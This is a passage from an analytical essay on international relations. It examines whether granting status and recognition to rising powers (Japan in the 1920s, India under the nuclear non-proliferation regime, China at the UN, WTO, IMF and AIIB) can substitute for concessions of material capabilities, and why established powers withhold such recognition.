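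The timing counts against status injury as the main cause of the break. The two clearest racial insults, in 1919 and 1924, came before years of cooperation, while the break followed economic collapse, conquest and political murder. Ward himself treats the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria as largely separate from status. But resentment still mattered because it gave opponents of the treaty an argument that many Japanese already believed, which they could use against the ratio as soon as its defenders lost power.

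Material interest alone doesn't explain Japan's exit very well either. Kato Tomosaburo had warned that Japan could not keep up with American shipbuilding, and leaving the treaty removed the limit on a much richer rival. The navy responded by building battleships far larger than the treaty's 35,000 tons, with guns bigger than its 16-inch limit. Officers who thought the ratio humiliating were more likely to take this gamble.

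The treaty confirmed Japan as one of the three leading naval powers, which pleased those who cared about membership in that group, but it humiliated those who cared about rank because it put in writing that Japan stood below the other two. Any agreement that grants a state high standing in return for a lower limit is open to the same objection, because accepting the limit means publicly accepting an inferior position.

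### India's refusal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, treated India less favourably than the ratio had treated Japan. It divides states into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs, and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all their nuclear material. In return they can obtain civilian nuclear technology.

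Indian leaders objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted states without nuclear weapons much more than states with them. They also had a security reason to stay out. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. In 1967 an Indian envoy visited Moscow, Washington and London to ask for protection against nuclear attack and came home without a firm guarantee. India's refusal to sign therefore both rejected second-class membership and kept a military option open, and the two motives cannot be separated using the historical record.

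In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate rules on nuclear sales. From 1992 the group required buyers outside the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which excluded India from most nuclear trade. India had given up material benefits to avoid an unequal status, though it had also kept the freedom to build a bomb.

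India carried out five more tests in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament that this was not "a status for others to grant". The United States imposed sanctions. In June, the Security Council stated that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty neither India nor Pakistan, which had also tested, could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

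### What the US-India agreement exchanged

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a settlement in July 2005. India published a plan in 2006 to separate its civilian and military facilities, and Congress changed American law to permit nuclear exports. In August 2008 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement. On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards, despite resistance from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India and the United States signed their cooperation agreement that October.

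| Part of the bargain | Terms |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The 2005 statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". Suppliers agreed to trade with it although it had not signed the treaty and kept its weapons. |
| Fuel and technology | India could buy uranium, reactors and components abroad. The United States promised to support a fuel reserve and agreed in principle to let India reprocess American-supplied fuel under safeguards. |
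| Safeguards | India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. |
| Other commitments | India promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing, tighten its export controls and support talks on a treaty to stop producing material for bombs. |
| Left outside | India kept eight power reactors, its fast breeder programme and its weapons facilities free of inspection, and could decide which future reactors to declare civilian. |

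Kruck and Zangl (2020), in *Power Shifts and Institutional Change*, describe India as offering safeguards in return for recognition in practice as a nuclear power. They call this strategy co-optation, in which a challenger wins the agreement of an institution's defenders with material promises. Their account is right about what India gave but leaves out that India also wanted fuel. In 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity because the country could not mine enough uranium. Within a year Russia, France and Kazakhstan were supplying fuel.

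India accepted inspections but hardly any reduction in its military capabilities. Anil Kakodkar, the head of its atomic energy department, argued publicly in February 2006 that putting the fast breeder programme under safeguards would harm India's strategic interests, and the programme stayed outside safeguards. Critics of the agreement argued that imported fuel would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs. Only the halt to testing clearly limited the weapons programme, and India had already adopted that on its own in 1998. American law gave India another reason to maintain the halt, because a new test would allow the United States to end cooperation.

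### Would recognition alone have satisfied India?

India's negotiators tied the safeguards to fuel. The 2006 separation plan promised permanent inspections together with assurances of supply, and reserved India's right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. A government that wanted only recognition would have had little reason to include that condition. India probably would not have opened 14 reactors to inspectors in return for a statement that it was a responsible state.

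An earlier episode gives some support to this conclusion. President Bill Clinton visited India and addressed its parliament in March 2000, giving India considerable public recognition less than two years after its nuclear tests. India still did not sign the treaty banning such tests, and it kept asking the United States to relax controls on nuclear, space and other advanced technology. But Clinton had not accepted India as a nuclear-armed state, so the visit tested the effect of ceremony more than the effect of full recognition.

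Fuel and technology alone would not have been enough either. India could have had both from 1970 by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, but it refused for almost four decades. The refusal suggests that India wanted more than electricity, although a desire for the weapons themselves may explain it just as well as a desire for status.

The settlement also bears on John Oates's suggestion, in the review of *Ascending Order*, that rising powers object to injustice as well as to low rank. In 2008 India accepted an exemption for itself that left the division between nuclear haves and have-nots in place for every other country, including Pakistan. Japan similarly asked for equality with the Western powers in 1919 while ruling Korea. Both governments argued for a general principle but would accept better treatment for their own country.

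### A shared limit and a special exemption

Differences in what Japan and India were offered help explain why Japan accepted a lower military limit and India did not. The Washington treaty also restricted the leading powers, which scrapped ships of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have required India to forgo nuclear weapons while five other states, including its main rival, China, kept theirs. Japan's leaders could tell their navy that a fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one might still be enough for defence, with the nearest American bases frozen. Indian leaders could not make a similar argument for having no nuclear weapons.

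Japan could build its own battleships but could hardly afford them, so a limit that saved money was attractive. India could build its own bombs but lacked uranium and access to foreign reactors, and it had reason to accept some inspections in a bargain that provided both. In each case the established powers offered standing together with relief from a material problem, so neither case shows how a state would respond to standing offered as compensation for a technology it badly needed and could not get.

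India's arrangement has lasted longer than Japan's, which may be because India gave up less and would lose fuel by leaving. India still lacks full recognition. It is not a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and when it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China objected that it had not signed the treaty. India already had the right to buy from the group's members, but it still waged a long diplomatic campaign for membership, which would mainly have given it a vote on the rules.

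## What did China do with the institutional standing it was given or refused?

China could object to India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it was already a member. It has also had full standing on the United Nations Security Council, where it has held a permanent seat since 1971. It joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, but on unequal terms. At the IMF its standing has been delayed, and its votes lag far behind its share of the world economy. It was refused standing when, after 2013, the United States backed away from the phrase in which Xi Jinping claimed something close to equality. China's conduct in the last four cases shows how one rising power responded to these different levels of recognition.

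### The Security Council seat

On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to give China's seat to the People's Republic and expel the representatives of the government in Taiwan. The United States had tried to keep a place for Taiwan in the Assembly, but other states, many of them recently independent, outvoted it. President Nixon was also seeking better relations with Beijing, because both governments feared the Soviet Union. This makes it hard to say how much of China's later conduct the seat explains.

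China used its Security Council seat cautiously. In the 1970s its delegates criticised both superpowers in speeches but often did not vote, and China cast only two public vetoes in its first 25 years on the Council. The first, in 1972, temporarily kept Bangladesh out of the United Nations in support of Pakistan. In January 1997 China vetoed a mission to observe a ceasefire in Guatemala, which recognised Taiwan, but relented within days. It later became the largest contributor of peacekeeping troops among the five permanent members.

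The seat did not slow China's weapons programmes. China first tested an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980 and kept testing nuclear weapons until 1996. It cut its army by about a million soldiers in the mid-1980s, but Deng Xiaoping's stated reasons were that a major war had become less likely and that the economy should come first.

China also defended the exclusiveness of permanent membership of the UN Security Council. When Brazil, Germany, India and Japan sought permanent seats in the early 2000s, China opposed Japan's bid. Status theories predict this, because status is scarce. But China also had reasons unrelated to status to deny a veto to a neighbour allied with the United States.

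### Joining the World Trade Organization on unequal terms

China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and entered the WTO in December 2001. It accepted terms that most members did not face. Other members could treat it as a non-market economy in anti-dumping cases for 15 years and use a special safeguard against surges of Chinese goods for 12 years. The WTO also reviewed China's compliance every year for the first eight years.

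China gained a great deal materially from joining the WTO. Membership secured its access to foreign markets and ended the annual debate in the US Congress over whether to renew normal tariffs on Chinese goods. Premier Zhu Rongji could also use the membership commitments against opponents of reform at home. Chinese exports grew from about $270 billion in 2001 to almost $1.6 trillion in 2010. The prospect of more trade was a good reason to sign terms that a government concerned only with equal treatment would have found hard to accept.

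Beijing objected to the non-market label, as Boris Yeltsin had objected to Russia's in 1997. When the 15 years ended in December 2016, the United States and the European Union kept using special methods to calculate duties on Chinese goods. China brought a case against the EU but suspended it in 2019 and let it lapse. As in Russia's case, the label affected both status and money, so the complaint does not show which mattered more to China.

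China has mostly defended the WTO since joining, although American officials accuse it of breaking the spirit of the rules through subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on the terms agreed. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment as a developing country in WTO negotiations. China gained little from this except a better reputation, but it gave up only a possible future advantage and kept its developing-country status and the advantages it already had.

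### Votes at the International Monetary Fund

Each member of the IMF has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, so the largest members' vote shares are slightly smaller than their quota shares. Major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States holds more than 15 per cent, so it can block them alone.

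In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift some voting power to rising economies. *IMF Reforms* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) explains that the package would give more representation to countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico. An IMF table (2010) gives the shares before and after the reform, in per cent. The "before" figures include an earlier change agreed in 2008.

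| Member | Quota before | Quota after | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | 3.81 | 6.07 |
| United States | 17.67 | 17.41 | 16.73 | 16.48 |
| Japan | 6.56 | 6.46 | 6.23 | 6.14 |
| Germany | 6.11 | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | 2.80 | 2.01 |

China gained almost 2.3 percentage points of the votes. The United States gave up only a quarter of a point, less than Germany or Saudi Arabia. The reform left China just behind Japan, although China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010.

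Chinese commentators discussed the change in terms of rank. Beijing Review (2010) quoted Shi Jianxun, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, who said that China had the third-largest share when it helped found the Fund in 1944 but had since fallen to sixth. He said sixth place "obviously didn't fit China's growing economic strength".

The reform could not take effect without American consent, and Congress withheld it for five years. Many opponents were more concerned about the Fund's large loans to European countries and the risk to American money than about China's rank. But Steven Ward points out that a refusal can look like a judgement on rank even when it has another cause, and this one delayed China's promised votes whatever the reason. Congress approved the package in December 2015, and the main amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF.

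While it waited, China both pressured and supported the Fund. Kruck and Zangl recount that in 2012 China threatened to withdraw from the Fund's efforts to contain the financial crisis unless the United States agreed to more even-handed monitoring of members' economies. That same year, China pledged $43 billion to the Fund's emergency resources. According to research summarised by Kruck and Zangl, pressure from the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) won only limited changes in the international financial institutions.

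The Fund could grant one kind of recognition without congressional approval. In November 2015 its board decided to add the renminbi to the basket of major currencies that sets the value of the Fund's reserve asset. China had prepared for the decision by opening its bond market to foreign central banks and disclosing more about its reserves. A year after the decision, with money leaving the country, it tightened capital controls. The prospect of joining the basket had encouraged reform, but membership did little to restrain Beijing when its economic interests changed.

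### Quota reform since 2023

China's shares of IMF quotas and votes, about 6.4 and 6.1 per cent, have hardly changed since the 2010 reform took effect. Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* points out that the next review to raise quotas, which ended in 2023, left the distribution unchanged because it increased every member's quota by 50 per cent. Emerging and developing economies account for about 60 per cent of world output but hold 40 per cent of the votes. China complained about this gap again in April 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025).

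Even the equal increase has stalled. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*, 2025). The increase needs consent from members with 85 per cent, which is impossible without the United States. Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the increase but that Congress had left it out of the spending bill it passed in March. In May the Fund extended the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). Bessent was still seeking approval in mid-October.

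The Fund's members have meanwhile agreed on principles for the next redistribution of quota shares, the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April. Under these principles, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but no single review may make an "excessive change" to any member's share. Members have not yet agreed on a new formula, and the review that might use one is due to end in 2028. A large and rapid increase in China's share is therefore unlikely.

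China has also sought more votes at the World Bank, but several governments stand in the way. Vestergaard and Wade interviewed the Bank's directors and staff about successive rounds of voting reform. They found that the United States resisted a meaningful increase for China, European countries did not want to give up their seats, and Japan was determined not to be overtaken. Each shareholder also has a right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. The United States could not give China a much larger vote on its own even if it wanted to.

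The United States now also wants to withdraw a material benefit from China. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that, in his October statement, Bessent called planned phase-outs of World Bank lending to China and Poland "an important milestone". Washington argues that China has grown too rich to borrow from the Bank, but it has not supported giving China a vote in proportion to that wealth.

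### Did delay at the Fund produce the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank?

Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, a year after the IMF reform missed its target date. In October 2014, 21 Asian countries signed a founding memorandum. The United States urged its allies to stay out, questioning whether the bank would meet high standards of governance and environmental protection. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* about a trend toward "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, but without the United States and Japan.

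Many people see the AIIB as a result of blocked reform. *The Delusion of Peak China*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that slow progress at the IMF and the World Bank frustrated Beijing, which responded by creating and supporting new institutions that it could lead. Its examples are the AIIB and the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded in 2014. If this is right, the AIIB is a leading example of a parallel institution, one founded by a state dissatisfied with its place in an existing institution. The claim would also be relevant to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China helped to found in 2026.

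The dates are consistent with this account but do not prove it. A Chinese think tank suggested an Asian infrastructure bank in 2009, before the IMF's governors agreed on the reform that Congress then delayed. The two institutions also do different work, since the IMF lends to governments short of foreign currency, while the AIIB finances projects such as power lines and roads. The emergency reserve fund that the BRICS countries set up in 2014 is a closer counterpart to the IMF. The AIIB's nearest equivalent is the Asian Development Bank, where every president has been Japanese and China holds only about 6 per cent of the shares.

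Asia also needed about $8 trillion of infrastructure between 2010 and 2020, according to a 2009 estimate by the Asian Development Bank. This need explains why poorer countries welcomed a new lender, but not why China founded one when it could have lent through its own state banks or offered more capital to existing institutions. Offering more capital, though, would have raised the same disputes over votes.

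Another explanation for the AIIB is that China wanted work for its steel, cement and construction firms, which could produce far more than the country needed after the building boom of 2009 and 2010. The bank is poorly designed for that purpose. It approved only about $1.7 billion of loans in its first year, firms from any country can bid for its contracts, and its largest borrower is India. China's state banks lent much more and could require borrowers to use Chinese contractors.

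A wish to lead explains the bank's design better. Its headquarters are in Beijing, both its presidents have been Chinese, and China holds about 26 per cent of the votes. Since the most important decisions need 75 per cent, China can block them, as the United States can at the IMF. No plausible reform of the IMF would have given China this much power. If Congress had acted on time, China would have received its 6 per cent of IMF votes sooner and would probably still have wanted a bank of its own.

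Congress's delay nevertheless helped Beijing. Chinese officials could point to a promise that Washington had not kept, and other governments could join the bank without appearing to reject a system that worked. American opposition probably also raised the bank's prestige, because so many allies openly ignored that opposition. The delay made a parallel bank easier to launch, but China's ambition and the demand for loans might have been enough to produce one anyway.

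The New Development Bank fits the essay's description less well. India proposed it in 2012, and its five founders put in equal capital and hold equal votes. China, with by far the largest economy of the five, accepted formal equality with South Africa, though it did obtain the bank's headquarters for Shanghai.

### Has the bank challenged the World Bank?

So far the AIIB has mostly supplemented the World Bank. In April 2016 the two signed an agreement to finance projects together, and the AIIB made most of its first loans jointly with the World Bank or other established lenders. It adopted similar environmental and social standards and won top credit ratings, which would have been difficult if it had ignored repayment risks. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB suspended its business with Russia and Belarus, although China refused to join Western sanctions.

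The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's independence from Beijing is less certain. In June 2023 the bank's Canadian communications director resigned and accused Chinese Communist Party members of dominating its management. The bank denied this, and Canada froze its participation. China's large share of the votes would let it resist any project it strongly opposed. But the bank gives Beijing influence mainly because other members think it is well run, and open political interference would put that reputation at risk.

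He and colleagues argue that China has defended many existing institutions while building new ones, with only partial success, to fill the space left by declining Western-led bodies. This suggests that being refused standing is not what led China to build them, since it may found a bank where it sees an opening whether or not anyone has denied it votes. They also think the United States has become more revisionist than China in international institutions.

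Their view that a change in voting shares does not in itself transform an institution fits what happened at the Fund. China's votes rose by more than half in 2016, but the Fund kept its lending conditions, its European leadership and the American veto. An established power can therefore grant more votes with little risk to an institution's purpose, but those votes are less useful to a state that wants to change what the institution does.

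### The phrase Washington dropped

In June 2013 Xi met President Barack Obama at the Sunnylands estate in California and promoted a "new type of great power relations". Chinese officials said this meant avoiding conflict and confrontation, respecting each other, and cooperating in ways that benefited both sides. In November Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, said Washington wanted to put a new model of major-power relations into practice. Three days later China declared an air defence zone over islands in the East China Sea that Japan administers. American officials gradually stopped using the phrase.

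Adopting the phrase would have transferred no votes, weapons or technology, but Washington still saw drawbacks. Chinese leaders linked mutual respect to what they called core interests, including Taiwan and Tibet. Japan and other allies worried that the phrase implied a bargain between two great powers at their expense. The United States was therefore declining possible commitments as well as recognition of China's status.

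The refusal had little visible effect on cooperation. In November 2014 Xi and Obama jointly announced targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and in September 2015 they agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking. China was also building artificial islands in the South China Sea, but it had begun by early 2014, before the American position was clear, and had taken control of a disputed reef from the Philippines in 2012. If the refusal hardened Chinese policy, the effect was slow or is hard to separate from disputes that already existed.

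### Do openness and fairness explain the pattern?

The last chapter of Rohan Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* applies Institutional Status Theory to China, and *The Delusion of Peak China* makes the same argument. Both argue that China cooperates in institutions that are open to its leadership and treat it fairly, such as the Security Council, the WTO, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the G20. It seeks reform where an institution is only partly open or fair, as at the IMF and the World Bank. It challenges the United Nations human rights system, which Western governments have used to single it out and where it has had little prospect of leading. China's government answers that criticism with annual reports on human rights violations in the United States.

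The theory explains why China cooperated on trade but resisted on human rights, which a state that simply accepted or rejected the whole order would not do. The WTO is still an awkward case, because one of the essay's tests of fairness is that an institution should not single out a rising power as inferior, and China's entry terms did so for 15 years. China cooperated anyway, most likely because it gained so much from trade. A simpler explanation for its resistance on human rights is that outside scrutiny threatens the Communist Party's control at home.

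The evidence in Mukherjee's China chapter is thinner than in his historical cases. John Oates notes in his review of *Ascending Order* that the chapter relies mainly on secondary sources, while the others draw heavily on primary ones. The China chapter can show that Chinese conduct matches the theory, but it gives much less evidence of what Chinese leaders were thinking.

*The Delusion of Peak China* recommends that Washington ask more of China where China's status is secure and accept reforms where it is not. For example, it says the United States should press China to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the Security Council. China has not done so, even though its standing is more secure there than almost anywhere else. The essay acknowledges that China sometimes puts its own interests above an institution's goals, but this means that standing leads to cooperation mainly on issues that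 matter less to China.

### Standing and capabilities grew together

A sceptic can conclude from this record that China took every seat it could get and built up its economy and armed forces at full speed. By 2024 its military spending had risen for 30 years in a row. It reached $314 billion that year, compared with $997 billion for the United States, according to figures cited by He and colleagues. China has launched three aircraft carriers, and in 2015 it adopted an industrial plan, Made in China 2025, to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. No international body had asked it to give up any of this in return for a seat.

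Kruck and Zangl note that China also promised material support before it obtained observer status at the Arctic Council, a forum of eight northern states, in 2013. Observers have no vote. China has shipping and mining interests in the Arctic, but the bargain shows that it would also offer resources for a minor place in an exclusive club. Promising support in exchange for a seat is much easier than accepting fewer weapons or less technology.

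Supporters of accommodation reply that China's standing was only partial. In 2024 it produced 16.6 per cent of the world's output but had about 6 per cent of the votes at the IMF. The WTO admitted it on special terms, the G7 has never admitted it, and the United States declined to call it an equal. A country in that position might well keep building the means to demand more. This reply is fair, but supporters could use it to explain away almost any outcome, since a rising power will always lack some honour.

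If recognition restrained the growth of capabilities, China should have held back most in the fields where others recognised it most fully. In the nuclear field, it has had the same legal rank as the United States since 1992, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. It kept a small arsenal for decades, but it had done so before joining too, so this restraint is weak evidence for the theory. Then, by the US Defense Department's estimates, its stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Its legal rank had not changed, while American missile defences had improved and relations with Washington had become much worse.

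## If recognition costs less than capabilities, why do established powers withhold it?

Established powers sometimes refuse or delay recognition even when granting it would take little from their material power. In 2013 the United States declined to adopt Xi Jinping's phrase about great-power relations, though adopting it would not have meant giving up any weapons or votes. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson blocked a single sentence on racial equality. Congress took five years to approve a change in IMF votes that reduced the US share by a quarter of a percentage point. One reason is that recognition that is easy to grant is often worth too little to the rising state to win anything in return. Another is that the kinds worth having require larger sacrifices from the established power, its allies and its politicians than are first apparent.

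### Deals that one side can reopen

A government that hands over territory, weapons or technology strengthens the state it is bargaining with, and that state can then ask for more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal to a conflict, but one side will later have a reason to break the deal, and no higher authority can enforce it.

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because its leaders did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Fearon's argument doesn't require greed or suspicion. Even if the two states understand each other's aims perfectly, the one that has grown stronger can get better terms next time,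 and it cannot credibly promise not to use that advantage.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell calculates how large a shift in power must be before a declining state would rather fight than concede. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what the two states are disputing, a declining state that cares enough about the future will fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the threshold is 100 points, which no shift can exceed. The commitment problem is therefore rarely a good argument for war between nuclear-armed states. But an established power can avoid strengthening a rival without fighting, by refusing to transfer capabilities, and a much smaller fear is enough to justify that.

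Making concessions in small steps can reduce the danger of war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide territory in successive rounds, where each division changes their chances of winning a war in the next round. If those chances change smoothly, the states never fight, and one gradually cedes territory to the other. This may end in a stable balance if extra territory adds little to military strength. If it adds a lot, the state that starts out larger eventually takes all of the other's territory. War becomes possible when a small concession produces a jump in power, as when one side gains a mountain pass.

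States can also bargain directly over the sources of power, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model without hidden information, that shifts in power never lead to war if states can do this. The Washington treaty of 1922 set such a limit by freezing Pacific bases. Such limits are much harder to apply to knowledge, because a supplier that can stop sending reactor fuel still cannot take back a design that another country's engineers have learned.

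Recognition changes the balance of power less than sharing capabilities does, so it gives the rising power less leverage to make further demands. It is also easier to take back, as when the other G8 members suspended Russia. This protects the established power but moves the commitment problem to it, because it cannot credibly promise to keep honouring the deal.

Another of Fearon's results suggests that recognition may achieve nothing if it is very easy to give. A rival learns nothing from a statement that a government can make without consequence, since the government would make it whatever it intended. Fearon applies this to threats, but it also holds for recognition. A rising state has little reason to believe an assurance of equal rank unless going back on it would hurt the established power, for instance by breaking a treaty or embarrassing its leaders at home.

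### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the rising state values. The numbers are invented. Let *r* be the recognition on offer and *c* the capabilities, each running from 0 (none) to 1 (everything the state wants). The weights *a* and *b* measure how much the state values each of them, and *k* is the value of its best alternative, such as refusing the deal and continuing to build up its forces. The state accepts if

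*a* × *r* + *b* × *c* ≥ *k*

Set *k* at 6. The table shows what recognition can achieve with no capabilities in the offer.

| Assumption about the rising state | Value of recognition alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It values recognition highly (*a* = 8) and expects to keep it | 8 × 0.75 = 6 | It accepts three-quarters of the recognition it wants |
| It values recognition half as much (*a* = 4) | 4 × 1 = 4 | Capabilities must supply the missing 2 |
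| It values recognition highly (*a* = 8) but sees a 40 per cent chance of losing it | 8 × 1 × 0.6 = 4.8 | It refuses |
| It values recognition only in proportion to its capabilities (*a* × *r* × *c*, with *a* = 8) | 8 × 1 × 0 = 0 | It refuses |

The first result assumes that standing substitutes for capabilities and that the state trusts the offer. Rohan Mukherjee's theory comes closest to this, provided the institution is open and fair. In the second case, standing still substitutes for capabilities, but the state wants more than recognition can supply. If *b* is 8, a quarter of the capabilities it wants would make up the shortfall.

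The third result assumes that revoked standing is worth nothing and that the state judges risks by their average outcome. Under these assumptions, full recognition is enough only if the chance of losing it is 25 per cent or less. A state that had to scrap ships or close factories in exchange would probably insist on a lower chance, since it could not quickly rebuild them.

In the last case, standing complements capabilities, as in Michelle Murray's account, where recognition makes a great power's weapons legitimate but does not replace them. Recognition reduces the share of capabilities the state demands, but never to zero. With *b* at 8, the state would demand 0.75 of the capabilities if it received no recognition, because 8 × 0.75 = 6. With full recognition, each unit of capability counts twice, so 0.375 is enough.

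The commitment problem arises because *k* can rise after the state accepts a deal. In the second case, the state accepts full recognition and a quarter of the capabilities. If the new technology makes its alternative more attractive and raises *k* from 6 to 7, those terms no longer satisfy it, and it will ask for 0.375 of the capabilities. Recognition alone would leave *k* roughly unchanged, unless it came with votes or control over a region.

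### When votes become power

Fearon mentions political parties that bargain over an electoral system, knowing that the result will determine their strength in later bargains. Votes in an international institution work similarly, and they can produce the kind of jump in bargaining power that makes small concessions dangerous.

The United States has 16.48 per cent of the votes at the IMF and needs more than 15 per cent to keep its veto. If it transferred 1.5 percentage points to China, it would still be the largest member, with roughly twice China's share of about 7.6 per cent, but it would lose its veto. An American government could therefore be unconcerned about China's rank in the Fund and still refuse the transfer. It would have less reason to object if the votes came from Europe.

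*The Delusion of Peak China* recommends that Washington cede some control of voting rights and help open the top posts in the international financial institutions to Chinese nationals. Opening the posts would not reduce Washington's voting power, since the head of the International Monetary Fund cannot outvote its members. But whoever holds such a post has a say in which proposals reach the board, so Washington would still give up some influence. Concessions that carry no influence are safest for the established power, and a rising state is also most likely to find them empty.

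### A club loses value as it grows

Even recognition without votes may disadvantage the states that already have it. Mukherjee argues in The Page 99 Test's *Rohan Mukherjee's Ascending Order* (2022) that the great powers maximise both their power and their status by managing the international order as an exclusive club. Rising powers want to join because the club is exclusive, and each new member makes it less so. Speaking to LSE Review of Books, Mukherjee called the great powers' reluctance to admit newcomers "understandable" and the real tragedy of great-power politics.

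Great-power status includes privileges that its holders would rather not name. *The Delusion of Peak China* argues that great powers write the rules and decide who may break them with impunity, and that China ultimately wants the right to be as hypocritical as the United States. Granting this equality would be a major concession even for a government that cared nothing for its own prestige, because it would have to tolerate conduct it now condemns in a rival.

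Dilution hurts some members more than others. A sixth veto on the Security Council would take little prestige from the United States, which would remain a great power even without a seat. Britain and France would lose more, because the veto is a larger part of what sets them apart from Germany or Japan. This may be why some of the firmest resistance comes from members just above the newcomer. Japan was determined not to let China overtake it at the World Bank, and China opposed a permanent Security Council seat for Japan.

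Status is always scarce, though, so scarcity alone cannot explain why established powers sometimes recognize newcomers. Britain treated the United States as an equal from the 1890s, and after 2005 the United States accepted India in practice as a nuclear-armed state. In both cases the established power had a use for the newcomer, or at least needed to avoid another opponent. Recognition dilutes the established powers' own status, but governments have accepted that loss when they expected enough in return.

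### Ward's three reasons for denial

Steven Ward gives a broader account in *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations*, identifying three processes that can lead an established power to deny a claim to status.

The first reason is anxiety about the established power's own position, since calling a rival an equal means admitting that it no longer stands alone at the top. Larson and Paul observe that concern for prosperity and basic security cannot easily explain the extent of the worry about rising powers, and they attribute part of it to a vaguer fear of clashing claims to greatness. Misunderstanding can add to this worry. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Ward cites Wohlforth's idea of a "status dilemma", in which two states would both be content with their rank if each knew what the other believed. Because neither can be sure, one may read an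 ambiguous act as a challenge and withhold recognition that it could safely have given.

The second process is a clash between the rights a rising power claims and those interests of an established power that have nothing to do with rank. In 1934, for example, Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed that the two countries recognise each other's predominance on their own sides of the Pacific. Even if the American government had thought Japan fully its equal, it would have had grounds to refuse, because it governed the Philippines and wanted access to trade with China. Such refusals are the hardest to avoid, because the established power would have to give up the interest to stop causing offence. Explaining the real reason might soften the insult if the rising power believed the explanation.

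Ward's third process is fear that accepting a claim would undermine ideas that support order abroad and at home. The rejection of the racial equality clause is a likely example. Australia restricted immigration by race, and the United States had racial segregation and laws against Asian immigration. A government that endorsed racial equality in the League's covenant would have given opponents of those policies an argument against them. The American exclusion of Japanese immigrants in 1924, which kept out very few people, may have had a similar motive.

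This last process matters most for the claim that established powers give up little by granting recognition. The clause would have required almost no ships or money, but the politicians who opposed it thought it endangered the social order they governed. Something similar might happen today if a democratic government had to acknowledge an authoritarian one as its political equal and not just as a powerful state. Ward suggests that analysts have underrated the domestic side of such refusals, particularly in the second and third processes.

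### Costs to allies and at home

When an established power recognizes a rival, its allies can see this as a demotion. Richard Nixon gave Japan almost no warning before announcing in July 1971 that he would visit Beijing, although Japan had followed Washington's policy of supporting Taiwan. Japan opened full diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did. The opening to China helped Washington in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, but Japan learned that it could not rely on Washington to consult it.

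Wu (2026), in *Status preservation vis-à-vis hegemonic misrecognition*, argues that allies depend on the leading power's recognition to keep their place in the international hierarchy. If it withdraws that recognition, they become unsure how they rank against the leader, their peers and outsiders. Wu's cases are Canada and Denmark, whose sovereignty Donald Trump questioned by talking of making Canada an American state and acquiring Greenland. Both governments tried to protect their standing without giving in. Their methods included public displays of status, appeals to shared norms, closer ties with other countries and selective concessions to Washington.

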